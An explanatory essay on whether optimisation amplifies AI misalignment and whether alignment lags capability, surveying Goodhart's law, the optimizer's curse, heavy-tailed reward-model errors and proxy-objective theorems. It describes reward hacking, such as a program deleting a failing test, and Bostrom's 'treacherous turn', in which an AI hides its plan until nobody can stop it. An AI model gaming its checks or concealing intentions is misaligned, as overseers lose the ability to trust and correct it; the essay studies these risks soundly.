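# Whether optimisation amplifies misalignment, and whether alignment takes longer than building a powerful AI

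## The two claims and the terms they use

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Two claims about it often appear together. The amplification claim is that a powerful optimiser, meaning a system that searches very effectively for whatever scores well on its goal, turns a small error in that goal into a large failure. The timing claim is that making such a system aligned takes longer than making it powerful. Together they form a common argument for worry, which is that the errors will be serious and that powerful systems will be built before people know how to remove them.

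Either claim could be true without the other. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes an imaginary bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. The factory keeps running for six months after it should have stopped, and the unsaleable stock bankrupts him. A small mistake ruins the owner because he discovers it late, but correcting it takes only one instruction, to stop when the warehouse is full. By contrast, a speech recogniser might mishear speakers of a rare dialect at the same rate even as it becomes more powerful. Nothing amplifies that error, but removing it may still take years because somebody has to find the speakers, record them and transcribe the recordings.

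The two claims therefore need different evidence. To test the amplification claim, researchers can measure how the outcome people care about changes as a system searches harder. The timing claim requires a comparison of how long alignment research, which makes AI systems pursue what their designers intend, and capability research, which makes them able to do more, each take. The claims also have different practical consequences. If only the amplification claim were true, a careful check before release would remove much of the danger, because developers could quickly fix whatever they found. If only the timing claim were true, people could use imperfect systems while developers fixed them, as they do with most software.

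### Where the claims come from

Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), first gave his warning in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. He had in mind programs that learned to play draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and instruction, could beat the people who had written them. Wiener concluded that people might not understand how a machine had reached its result until long after it had finished, when criticism would be useless. He therefore argued that understanding had to keep pace with performance. He also wanted designers to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He thought a machine that learned strategy from a war game with badly chosen rules could win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

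Both claims appear here in an early form. But Wiener was mostly comparing the speed of a running machine with that of the person watching it, whereas the timing claim compares the progress of two lines of research.

That comparison is much clearer in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the name "Friendly AI" for AI built to have chosen motivations. He thought it more likely that Friendly AI was possible but nobody would manage it in time than that it was impossible. He argued that faster computers let researchers get results from techniques they barely understand, so the understanding needed to build an AI keeps falling. He saw no obvious reason why faster computers should help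 anyone make an AI friendly, and he expected the groundwork for that to take years. The chapter offers arguments rather than measurements, and Yudkowsky wrote that he had found no major earlier works to cite. One route to disaster he described was that researchers would assemble an AI from working pieces without deeply understanding the whole, which is not far from how developers build neural networks now.

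The philosopher Nick Bostrom added a reason why trial and error might not help. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI finds an unwelcome way to achieve its goal but is still too weak to carry it out against resistance, so it hides the plan until nobody can stop it. On this view, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence about later behaviour. Bostrom calls the unwelcome way of achieving the goal "perverse instantiation". An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) recounts one of his examples, in which an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, lists the lack of a second chance among the features of failures this severe. If that is right, even a quick repair comes too late, and the timing claim matters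 much more. But the lack of a second chance is an assumption about how powerful the system is and how well it plans, and it does not follow from either claim.

Later writers argued for the claims separately. Scott Garrabrant argued for amplification in the 2018 essay *Optimization Amplifies*, and Yudkowsky argued for the timing claim in a proposition about how much longer an aligned system takes to develop.

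### Optimisers and objectives

Yudkowsky defined an optimisation process as a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces". He gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that the car will end up at the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend had started from another street. Natural selection has no mind, but it qualifies as an optimisation process because it has found working bodies among a vastly larger number of arrangements that would not work. An optimisation process can also be narrow, like the chess computer Deep Blue, which was a very strong optimiser over chess moves only.

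In machine learning, "optimiser" can refer to a training procedure or to the network it produces, and confusing the two leads to mistakes. A training procedure is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that score well. The finished network may also be an optimiser, meaning that it plans towards a goal of its own, but it need not be. Much of the older argument is based on the assumption that it is.

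Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for options that score high on some measure. Some people use the phrase for the effort that goes into a search, such as the hours of computing, but more effort does not always mean stronger selection. A good method can find a much higher-scoring option in a minute than a poor one finds in a week.

The measure being optimised matters as much as how strongly it is optimised. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy objective is the measurable stand-in that the system is selected or trained to score well on. For the owner of the bottle factory, the true objective is something like a profitable business, and the proxy is the number of bottles. Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its designers intend. It differs from incompetence. A factory that turns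 out cracked bottles is incompetent, but Wiener's factory is misaligned because it does well at a task its owner did not intend.

Three further terms describe how a proxy can diverge from the true objective. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises the measure. Over-optimisation is the range in which the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a program meant to fix a fault might delete the test that detects it.

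### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text and compare its prediction at each position with the actual next token. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token, so it is close to zero when the probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the penalty, adjusts each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process on the next batch of text.

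The result is a model that continues text in the style of its sources, whether or not the continuation is useful. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers, and after that with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, or whole sequences of actions if it is operating a computer. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

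When a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is right, the reward can come from that check. For tasks without such a check, such as giving sound advice or a clear explanation, developers often build a reward model. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network to predict the choices, and use its output as the reward for far more answers than people could read. The reward model is a proxy objective because it approximates the judgements of the people who compared the answers, and those judgements only approximate what the developers want. A set of tests is also a proxy, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. In both cases, more reinforcement learning against the same reward generally means more optimisation pressure.

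### Two sources of misalignment

Misalignment can enter when designers specify the objective or when training instils a goal.

In Wiener's factory and war game examples, the designers specify the wrong objective. The machine does exactly what its score rewards, but the score leaves out something that matters, so a better search only makes the machine better at pursuing the wrong objective.

A possibly apocryphal story about camouflaged tanks illustrates the other case. The US Army wanted a neural network to recognise tanks hidden among trees. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and it then correctly classified all of another 100 that they had held back. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather rather than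 detect tanks. The stated objective, to label the pictures correctly, was the right one, but two different rules fitted the data equally well and the network learned the wrong rule. When a system with goals learns the wrong goal in this way, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation.

The two cases differ in how they can be detected and fixed. If the objective was wrong, the score stays high while the results get worse, so the designers have to look at something other than the score. If training instilled a different goal, the score may look perfect until conditions change, and then it tends to fall. Fixing a wrong objective means writing a better one, which may be easy or beyond anyone's ability. To correct an unwanted goal, the designers need training data in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, or a way to look inside the network and see what it has learned.

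Yudkowsky similarly distinguished philosophical failure (trying to build the wrong thing) from technical failure (misunderstanding how one's own system works). He called the categories fuzzy, and some proposals fall into both. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. If the recogniser has learned to respond to pictures of smiles as well as to happy people, that training mistake becomes part of the next system's objective. A reward model can pass on an error to the model trained with it in the same way.

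### Counting optimisation in bits

Talk of "more" or "less" optimisation needs a scale. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one that takes only a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal:

bits of optimisation = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

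The LessWrong wiki's entry *Optimization* gives the example of picking the best of 1,000,000 options, which is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9, bits of selection. Each bit halves the remaining options, so picking the better of two is one bit and picking the best of 1,024 is ten. With blind sampling, each extra bit doubles the number of tries needed, so going from the best of a million to the best of a billion adds only about ten bits.

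The count uses only the order of the outcomes and ignores the distances between them, so the best of a million may be far better than the runner-up or scarcely better at all. It also depends on which ranking one uses. An option that represents 19.9 bits of selection on the proxy may be ordinary on the true objective, and the amplification claim is largely about that gap. The count doesn't measure difficulty either. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that climbing a single hill seems to take less ability than finding the highest of many peaks, even if a random search would be equally likely to reach either summit. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question of effort, which he was not trying to measure. He also accepted that nobody can calculate the figure exactly for most real problems.

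Manheim (2019), in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, observed that counting bits suits a search that draws options at random and keeps the best, which is a poor description of how gradient descent trains neural networks. Gradient descent changes the current network in steps, using only local information at each step. It can therefore reach settings that random sampling would practically never hit, but it can also miss a much better region elsewhere. One reader suggested measuring how far training narrows the range of weights that a network might end up with. Manheim objected that this figure would not be comparable with Yudkowsky's.

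Researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much training has changed a language model's output probabilities. It compares the probability P(x) that the trained model gives to each output x with the probability Q(x) that the model gave it before that training: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) ÷ Q(x)]. The divergence is zero if training has changed none of these probabilities. It is about 19.9 bits if training has confined the model to a set of outputs that together had a one-in-a-million chance before, without changing their relative probabilities.

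## How choosing the highest score magnifies small errors

The simplest argument for the amplification claim is about probability. A single draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* gives 0.006%, which also counts draws below −4.) The largest of a million draws will almost certainly exceed 4, because about 32 of them are expected to. In the same way, an engineer who picks a design at random can ignore a fault that affects one design in 30,000. But if the fault raises a design's score, a search for the highest-scoring of a million designs will probably return a faulty one.

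Garrabrant's other example is about small changes to the target. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from .499, it will be near 0 about half the time and near 1 about half the time. The same is true for .501. With 1,000 numbers, the one furthest from .499 is near 1 93% of the time. With 10,000, the chance that it is near 0 is about one in a billion, and the number furthest from .501 is just as reliably near 0. This happens because 1 is 0.002 further from .499 than 0 is. In a small sample, the largest and smallest numbers miss 1 and 0 by much more than 0.002, so which one is further from .499 is mostly chance. In a large sample they miss by much less than 0.002, so the largest number is almost always further away.

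The example is weaker evidence of large failures than it looks. Suppose the designers want the number furthest from .501 but search by mistake for the one furthest from .499. They get 1 instead of 0, the opposite end of the range, but by their own standard they lose only 0.002. More generally, if the proxy score never differs from the true value by more than d, the highest-scoring option has a true value within 2d of the best available, however hard the search. (The winner's true value is at least its score minus d. Its score is at least as high as that of the truly best option, whose score is at least its true value minus d.) A large failure therefore requires a large error on at least one option, so the amplification claim has to be about errors that are small in ordinary cases or on average but large in a few cases.

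Garrabrant thinks AI alignment needs some of the mathematician's precision because optimisation turns tiny probabilities into large ones. His essay opens with a puzzle that shows how scientists and mathematicians differ. Apart from 1, 82,000 is the smallest number whose digits are all 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody knows whether any larger number has this property in base 6 as well. A rough probability argument suggests that none does, and a check of all numbers up to 2,000 digits found none. Garrabrant says a scientist would accept that none exists, while a mathematician would still call the problem open. He would trust the scientist on this puzzle, and on asteroids and plagues, but for alignment he wants the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines and rockets. He does not ask for certainty.

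A reviewer on the forum LessWrong complained that the puzzle supports the opposite conclusion. Building a superintelligence will not change whether the number exists, so the reviewer thought that betting humanity's survival on its non-existence looks attractive compared with the odds that some people give for AI, and that alignment might offer similar bets. Garrabrant meant the puzzle as a contrast with AI, but the complaint is still right about one limit to his argument. A powerful search can find bad options even when they are rare, but not when there are none. Ordinary testing, however, can usually support only the claim that they are rare.

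### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be right on average, but the winner's is probably too high because an error in its favour helped it win. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In one of their illustrations, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate.

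The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, but more slowly than the paper first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the original figures to a fault in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22. When they are two apart, the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.21 on average. A disappointed chooser may still have chosen well. In the example with three equal options, the chooser loses nothing by picking the option with the highest estimate, because the other two are no better.

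A larger example separates the two. Let each option have a true value V and an error X, both independent and standard normal, and let the proxy score be their sum, M = V + X. Because V and X have the same distribution, on average each accounts for half of any given score. A search that keeps the highest-scoring option gives these averages:

| Options searched | True value of the winner | Overstatement by the proxy | True value of the best option |
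|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's score exceeds its true value by 3.4 after a search of a million options, compared with 1.8 after a search of a hundred. But the winner's true value grows just as much, and is always about 71% of what a search with perfect information would find. More optimisation therefore makes the proxy a less accurate forecast but still gives a better result. If every real proxy behaved like this, the claim that optimisation amplifies misalignment would hold for the error but not for the outcome.

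The result changes if some estimates are much noisier than others. Yudkowsky gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth minus $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad options about 90% of the time, so the average result is about minus $17, compared with minus $5 for choosing at random. Selection does harm here because the worst options have the largest errors, even though every error is normally distributed and every estimate is right on average.

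Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate with "disciplined skepticism". The chooser starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how valuable such options usually are, and moves each estimate towards it, moving noisy estimates furthest. In the normal example, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment without changing the winner. In the ten-option example, it also changes the winner, provided the chooser knows which estimates are noisy. Yudkowsky objects that the chooser could be wrong about this too, and that a very wide search would find options for which the correction fails.

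Yudkowsky combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's Curse. A powerful system that maximises a proxy will tend to find options where the proxy exceeds the true objective, because those options have unusually high scores. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to cheat. He expects the problem to grow with the number of options the system can find.

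Designers could make the system treat its objective as an uncertain estimate of what people want, and listen when they correct it, but Yudkowsky replies that somebody must still define what it is estimating. Suppose the designers define human values as the output of some procedure applied to human brains. While the system knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop" as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain, finds that the procedure's output is to give everyone heroin, and has nothing more to learn from the shouting. The definition was flawed from the start, but the flaw didn't matter while the system knew little about brains. Yudkowsky also accepted that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and much of the later mathematics is an attempt to supply them.

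### Four types of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. The effect in the normal example is the one it calls regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. Every inexact measure has this effect, but if it is the only one present, selecting still achieves more of the goal than not selecting.

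In extremal Goodhart, choosing the highest scores leads to conditions where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. For example, an instrument may measure wind speed accurately up to its design limit but read too low beyond it, so a formula that predicts damage from its readings will fail in the strongest storms. A formula can also fail because it is too simple. A straight line may fit a curve well over the measured range, but choosing the most extreme predictions leads to cases outside that range, where the curve bends away from the line.

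Causal Goodhart happens when acting on the proxy changes how it relates to the goal. Wind measurements may correctly identify a good place for windmills, but building enough of them there slows the wind. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure without affecting how much the pupils have learned.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. That agent can use any of the other Goodhart effects, such as by tampering with the measure or looking for conditions in which it fails. In one story, which may be untrue, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect the money.

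Arguments for large failures rely mostly on the extremal, causal and adversarial effects. A more powerful system can reach conditions less like those in which people chose the proxy, and it can change more of the world. Most of the theorems concern regressional Goodhart because it is much easier to model. They show that even random error can sometimes cancel all the benefit of optimisation, depending on how common extreme errors are.

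### Heavy-tailed errors

In the normal example, an option could score 6 with a true value of 0 and an error of 6. But options where both are 3 are about 8,000 times as common, because extreme values are so rare in normal distributions. They are far more common in heavy-tailed errors. Formally, the chance of a heavy-tailed error above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) as x grows, for every positive t.

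Suppose the true value is still standard normal, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Among a million options, the largest error is typically about 100, while the highest true value is about 5. The winner is almost always the option with the largest error, and its true value averages about 0.04, compared with 3.4 when the errors are also normal. The winner among only a hundred options has a much higher true value on average. As the number of options grows, the winner's expected true value first rises and then falls back towards the average of all options.

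*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of this result. It models optimisation as keeping only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. Both of the following results assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error is somewhat more than heavy-tailed and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the remaining options returns to the average across all options. If the error has a lighter tail than any exponential distribution and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options rises without limit.

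They also examined the penalty, based on KL divergence, that developers often use to keep a language model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that errors follow the distribution in the last example, and that the earlier model gives an answer with an error above a million once in 10¹⁸ answers. If training raises this to once in 100,000, the average proxy score rises by at least 10 points. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so the divergence is only about 0.0004 bits and the average true value hardly changes. With rarer and larger errors, the average score can be arbitrarily high and the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Kwa and colleagues proved this part without assuming that the error is independent of the true value. But they proved only that such a model exists, and thought training would more likely produce something else.

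The word "catastrophic" in the paper's title means that optimisation loses all its benefit, not that it leaves things worse than before. How bad that is depends on the starting point. If training leaves a language model no better than before, the money spent on it is wasted, but a very capable system that acts no better than at random could do a great deal of damage.

Researchers can partly test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random text, and those that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 sequences from a chat model. The scores for the chat model's text looked roughly normal, and the results for random text were either similar or ambiguous. They then searched directly for high-scoring text. If the chat model used their best find 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only two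 or three hundredths of a point, with a divergence of 13.35 nats, or about 19 bits. This is reasonable evidence against a heavy tail in Starling, but weaker evidence about current systems, which are far larger and often also learn from automatic checks. The researchers also measured the tail of the score rather than the tail of the error, and the two could differ, though they thought this unlikely.

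A developer can rule out a heavy tail by capping the reward. This prevents enormous errors from dominating the average, but the capped reward may leave out something important. Kwa and colleagues point out that if developers confine a trading system's reward to a fixed range, the system has no reason to take huge gains or losses into account.

### Errors that depend on the true value

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens for several combinations of true value and error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds cases in which the error depends on the true value. Both model optimisation as increasingly strict selection on the proxy, as Kwa and colleagues do. In a power law, such as the 1/x³ example, the chance of an extreme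 value falls as a power of its size.

| True value | Error | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | True value rises without limit |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | Proxy and true value become almost perfectly correlated |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | True value rises, then levels off below 1 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | True value rises, then falls back to its average |
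| Exponential | Power law, larger where the true value is low | True value falls towards zero, its minimum |
| Exponential on the negative side, so the worst outcomes have no limit | Power law, with the heaviest tail for the worst outcomes | True value falls without limit |

The same correlation between proxy and true value can allow very different amounts of selection, depending on how the true value and the error are distributed. With a uniform true value and a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a correlation of 0.99 is too low to justify keeping fewer than the top 14% of options. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal distributions and a correlation of 0.99, their formula implies that the proxy stays informative among the top options until selection narrows to about one option in 50 billion, and the true value keeps rising even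 beyond that point.

In the last two rows, the outcome becomes worse than the average without selection. The largest errors occur where the true value is lowest, so selecting for large errors also selects for bad outcomes. The last row is a worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed to prove that the loss can be unlimited. The average error is zero and its variance is the same at every true value, so checking either would not reveal the danger.

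They also simulated a recommendation system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has shown them. The measure used to choose the system underestimated this effect, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across the candidate systems. Among 100,000 candidates, one scored 56,539 on the goal, while the candidate that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal. The researchers warn that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a measure can correlate strongly with a goal and still select a candidate that almost completely fails to achieve it.

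A common objection to the theorems that assume independence is that the errors people worry about in AI are not independent. On a human face, a smile usually indicates happiness. If a system fills the world with pictures of smiling faces, the number of smiles no longer indicates happiness, and random noise poorly describes what went wrong. The rule that lighter tails are safer can also fail under dependence. In the case Majka and El-Mhamdi studied with an exponentially distributed true value, a lighter tail on the error makes the true value fall faster.

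Removing errors from only some options can make selection worse. If true values are standard normal and every option has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2, stricter selection raises the average true value of the selected options without limit. Removing the error from every option whose true value is above 1 or below −1 makes the proxy more accurate, but the average then levels off at about 1 under very strict selection. The excellent options no longer have positive errors to raise their scores, so mediocre options with very large positive errors score highest.

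### Whether harm is the normal case

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, sort these outcomes into three regimes. Optimising the proxy remains useful in the benign regime, becomes useless in the weak regime, and does harm in the strong regime. (Majka and El-Mhamdi use "benign" more narrowly, for cases in which the proxy and the true value lose their correlation but the true value still reaches its maximum.) Maier and colleagues argue that the strong regime is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, because nobody can write down the true objective. Nobody can therefore measure the tail of the error, which can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves out. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation before they know at what point it becomes harmful.

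Their premise about measurement is a good reason for caution, but it does not establish which regime is normal. The theorems describe particular distributions, and if we don't know the distribution, the benign and weak regimes are also possible. The argument that the error grows in neglected respects rests on how proxies for human goals usually go wrong, so it needs support from outside the theorems. It also matters whether the true value has a limit. If it does and the error does not, strong selection will eventually find options whose scores come mainly from error.

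The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong separated two claims that people often combine under Goodhart's law. The first, that maximising a proxy achieves less than maximising the true objective directly, is true almost by definition. The second, that maximising the proxy eventually makes the true value fall, is not always true. Suppose an objective V falls when a system pushes the proxy U very high. Define another objective V′ = 2U − V. In ordinary conditions U and V are about equal, so V′ is about equal to them too, and U looks like an equally good proxy for both objectives. But when U rises and V falls, V′ rises more than twice as fast as U. Armstrong called this a reverse Goodhart problem.

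The construction is artificial, but Armstrong also gave a natural example. A person who cares about everyone's total welfare might use a cautious proxy that gives extra weight to people who are badly off. When that proxy rises to extreme levels, the total rises even faster. So we need to know something about the objective and how the proxy differs from it before we can expect harm. One common reason to expect harm is that the proxy omits something people value, and increasing what it includes uses up what it omits.

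### Limits that turn a search off course

Over-optimisation can happen without heavy tails. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains it geometrically for reinforcement learning with finite rewards and a finite number of states and actions. Each policy, or rule for choosing actions, corresponds to a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The possible points form a shape with flat sides and corners, and the average reward increases steadily in one direction across it. The proxy and the true objective each have their own direction, and the angle between these directions measures how much the two objectives differ.

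A walker in a walled field illustrates the argument. She wants to go as far north as possible, but her compass points north-east, 45 degrees off. In the open field, following the compass also takes her north. Then she reaches a wall that runs 30 degrees south of east. Walking along the wall still gives her some progress in the compass direction, because the two directions are only 75 degrees apart, but it also takes her south. The compass error is still 45 degrees, but the wall has blocked the directions that served both goals and left one that serves the proxy (north-east) at the expense of the true objective (north).

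This account gives a rule for stopping. If the walker knows that the compass is at most 45 degrees off, every direction within 45 degrees of it is safe, so she should stop when the wall forces her further from it than that. In general, when the angle between the two objectives is at most θ, training should stop once it moves in a direction more than 90° − θ from the proxy's. In experiments, Karwowski and colleagues' approximation to this rule prevented over-optimisation every time. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because it guards against the worst true objective within the permitted angle. A developer can use the rule to find the danger point in advance, despite the claim that nobody can, but only if they already have a limit on the angle. For an objective that nobody can write down, that limit may be as hard to find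 as the tail of the error.

### How much a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtain a guarantee from less information. They start with a base policy, the behaviour that designers had in mind or observed when they chose the proxy. They call a proxy correlated if its reward and the true reward have a correlation r above zero across the states and actions that the base policy produces. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as the cars behave roughly like human drivers. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy did.

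The guarantee limits how far the new policy moves from the base policy, as measured by the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ P(x)² ÷ Q(x) − 1. Here x is a combination of state and action, Q(x) is how often the base policy produces it, and P(x) is how often the new policy does. If gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, one way to write the bound is:

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] ÷ r

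This follows from splitting the proxy into a part that varies linearly with the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. The remainder has a standard deviation of at most √(1 − r²), and a policy shift of size χ² can raise its average by at most √χ² standard deviations. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward. The argument requires finite variances and a new policy that only does things the base policy has some chance of doing, but it does not require independence or light tails.

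Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed under the base policy and has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward. Choosing from the top 10% of outcomes by proxy reward raises the proxy by 1.76 standard deviations and the true reward by at least 0.5. For the top 1%, the lower bound on the true gain is negative, so a gain is not guaranteed. With a correlation of 0.99, the guaranteed gain for the top 1% is about 1.3. For the top one in a million, the correlation would have to be about 0.99999 to guarantee any gain. The true reward may well rise without a guarantee, as it does in the normal example, but the correlation alone does not ensure it.

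The chi-squared divergence also detects the change that the KL divergence misses. When training raises the frequency of an answer from once in 10¹⁸ to once in 100,000, the KL divergence is about 0.0004 bits, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. This is because chi-squared uses the ratio of the new frequency to the old, while KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, so a huge increase in a very rare answer adds little to the total. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues found that limiting how much the visited states and actions changed gave a higher true reward than optimising the proxy alone.

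This protection also makes it harder for a system to do something new, because a brilliant plan that the base policy would produce once in 10¹⁸ attempts gets the same chi-squared penalty as an equally rare way of cheating. The bound is therefore most useful when the base policy is already capable and needs only a modest improvement.

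## Why leaving something out of an objective can be catastrophic

Suppose a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in an online discussion, *The Myth of AI*, that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

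A system pushes an omitted variable to an extreme when changing that variable helps raise its score. The program in Wiener's bottle factory is scored on bottles and not on money, but every bottle costs a little money to make. It therefore scores highest by spending all the money, even if the last of it buys only one more bottle. Changing an omitted variable that has no effect on the score doesn't help the system, so Russell's "often" is an important qualification.

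### Competition for the same resources

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made the argument precise in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, everything people value competes for the same limited resources. The philosopher Sven Neth explains and criticises the model in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

A state of the world s is a list of n numbers, one for each feature that people value, such as happiness or beauty. Feature i cannot fall below a lower bound bᵢ, and a state is feasible only if its cost c(s) is at most zero. The cost and the true utility u(s) depend on all n features, but the proxy utility û(s) depends on only k of them. All three functions are continuous, and each rises whenever a feature it depends on rises and the others stay the same.

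Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation settles on a feasible state with the highest possible proxy utility, every feature omitted from the proxy is at its lower bound there. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes.

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. Each extra unit of either feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so the best state is balanced, with both features at about 3.32 and a total of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, the system ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at zero, for a total of 4.25. Optimising the proxy therefore lowers true utility if the system starts with 3 of each feature, a total of 6,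 but raises it slightly if the system starts with 2 of each, a total of 4.

The lower bound on beauty prevents a worse result. If beauty could fall to −10, the system would push it that low, giving up ten units of beauty for an extra 0.07 units of happiness. Happiness would reach 4.32, and the total would be about −5.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second result gives a condition under which such losses have no limit. The condition is that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that fit the budget and reach at least that level is compact (bounded and including its own edges), ignoring the features' lower bounds. Moving far enough in any direction then either breaks the budget or takes true utility below the chosen level. They proved that this condition holds exactly when, for every proxy that omits a feature and every level of utility, there is an omitted feature such that optimising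 the proxy eventually pushes true utility to that level or below if the feature's lower bound is low enough.

The condition rules out cases in which the proxy happens to favour the right feature. Suppose the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Moving one unit of the budget from x to y loses one unit of true utility and gains two, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility.

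Neth has two objections to the second result. It guarantees a large loss only if the lower bounds are low enough, which they may not be. It also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although such functions still allow harm. Neth illustrates this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps utility between 0 and 1. In the example where beauty can fall to −10, utility then drops from 0.998 to 0.003 if the system starts from 3 of each, even though compactness fails. One of Neth's alternatives starts from the assumption that no best feasible state has every omitted feature at its minimum. Optimising the proxy then cannot lead to a best state, but this does not prove that it leads to a worse state than the starting point. The theorems also describe only where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins.

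### Wrong weights and rare errors

An objective that includes every feature people value can still be dangerous. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with each of these features but trade them off differently than people do. If the features have upper and lower limits, then for any feasible state in which no feature can rise unless another falls, some proxy of this kind will lead a powerful optimiser to that state, however little people like it. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but with some weightings the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

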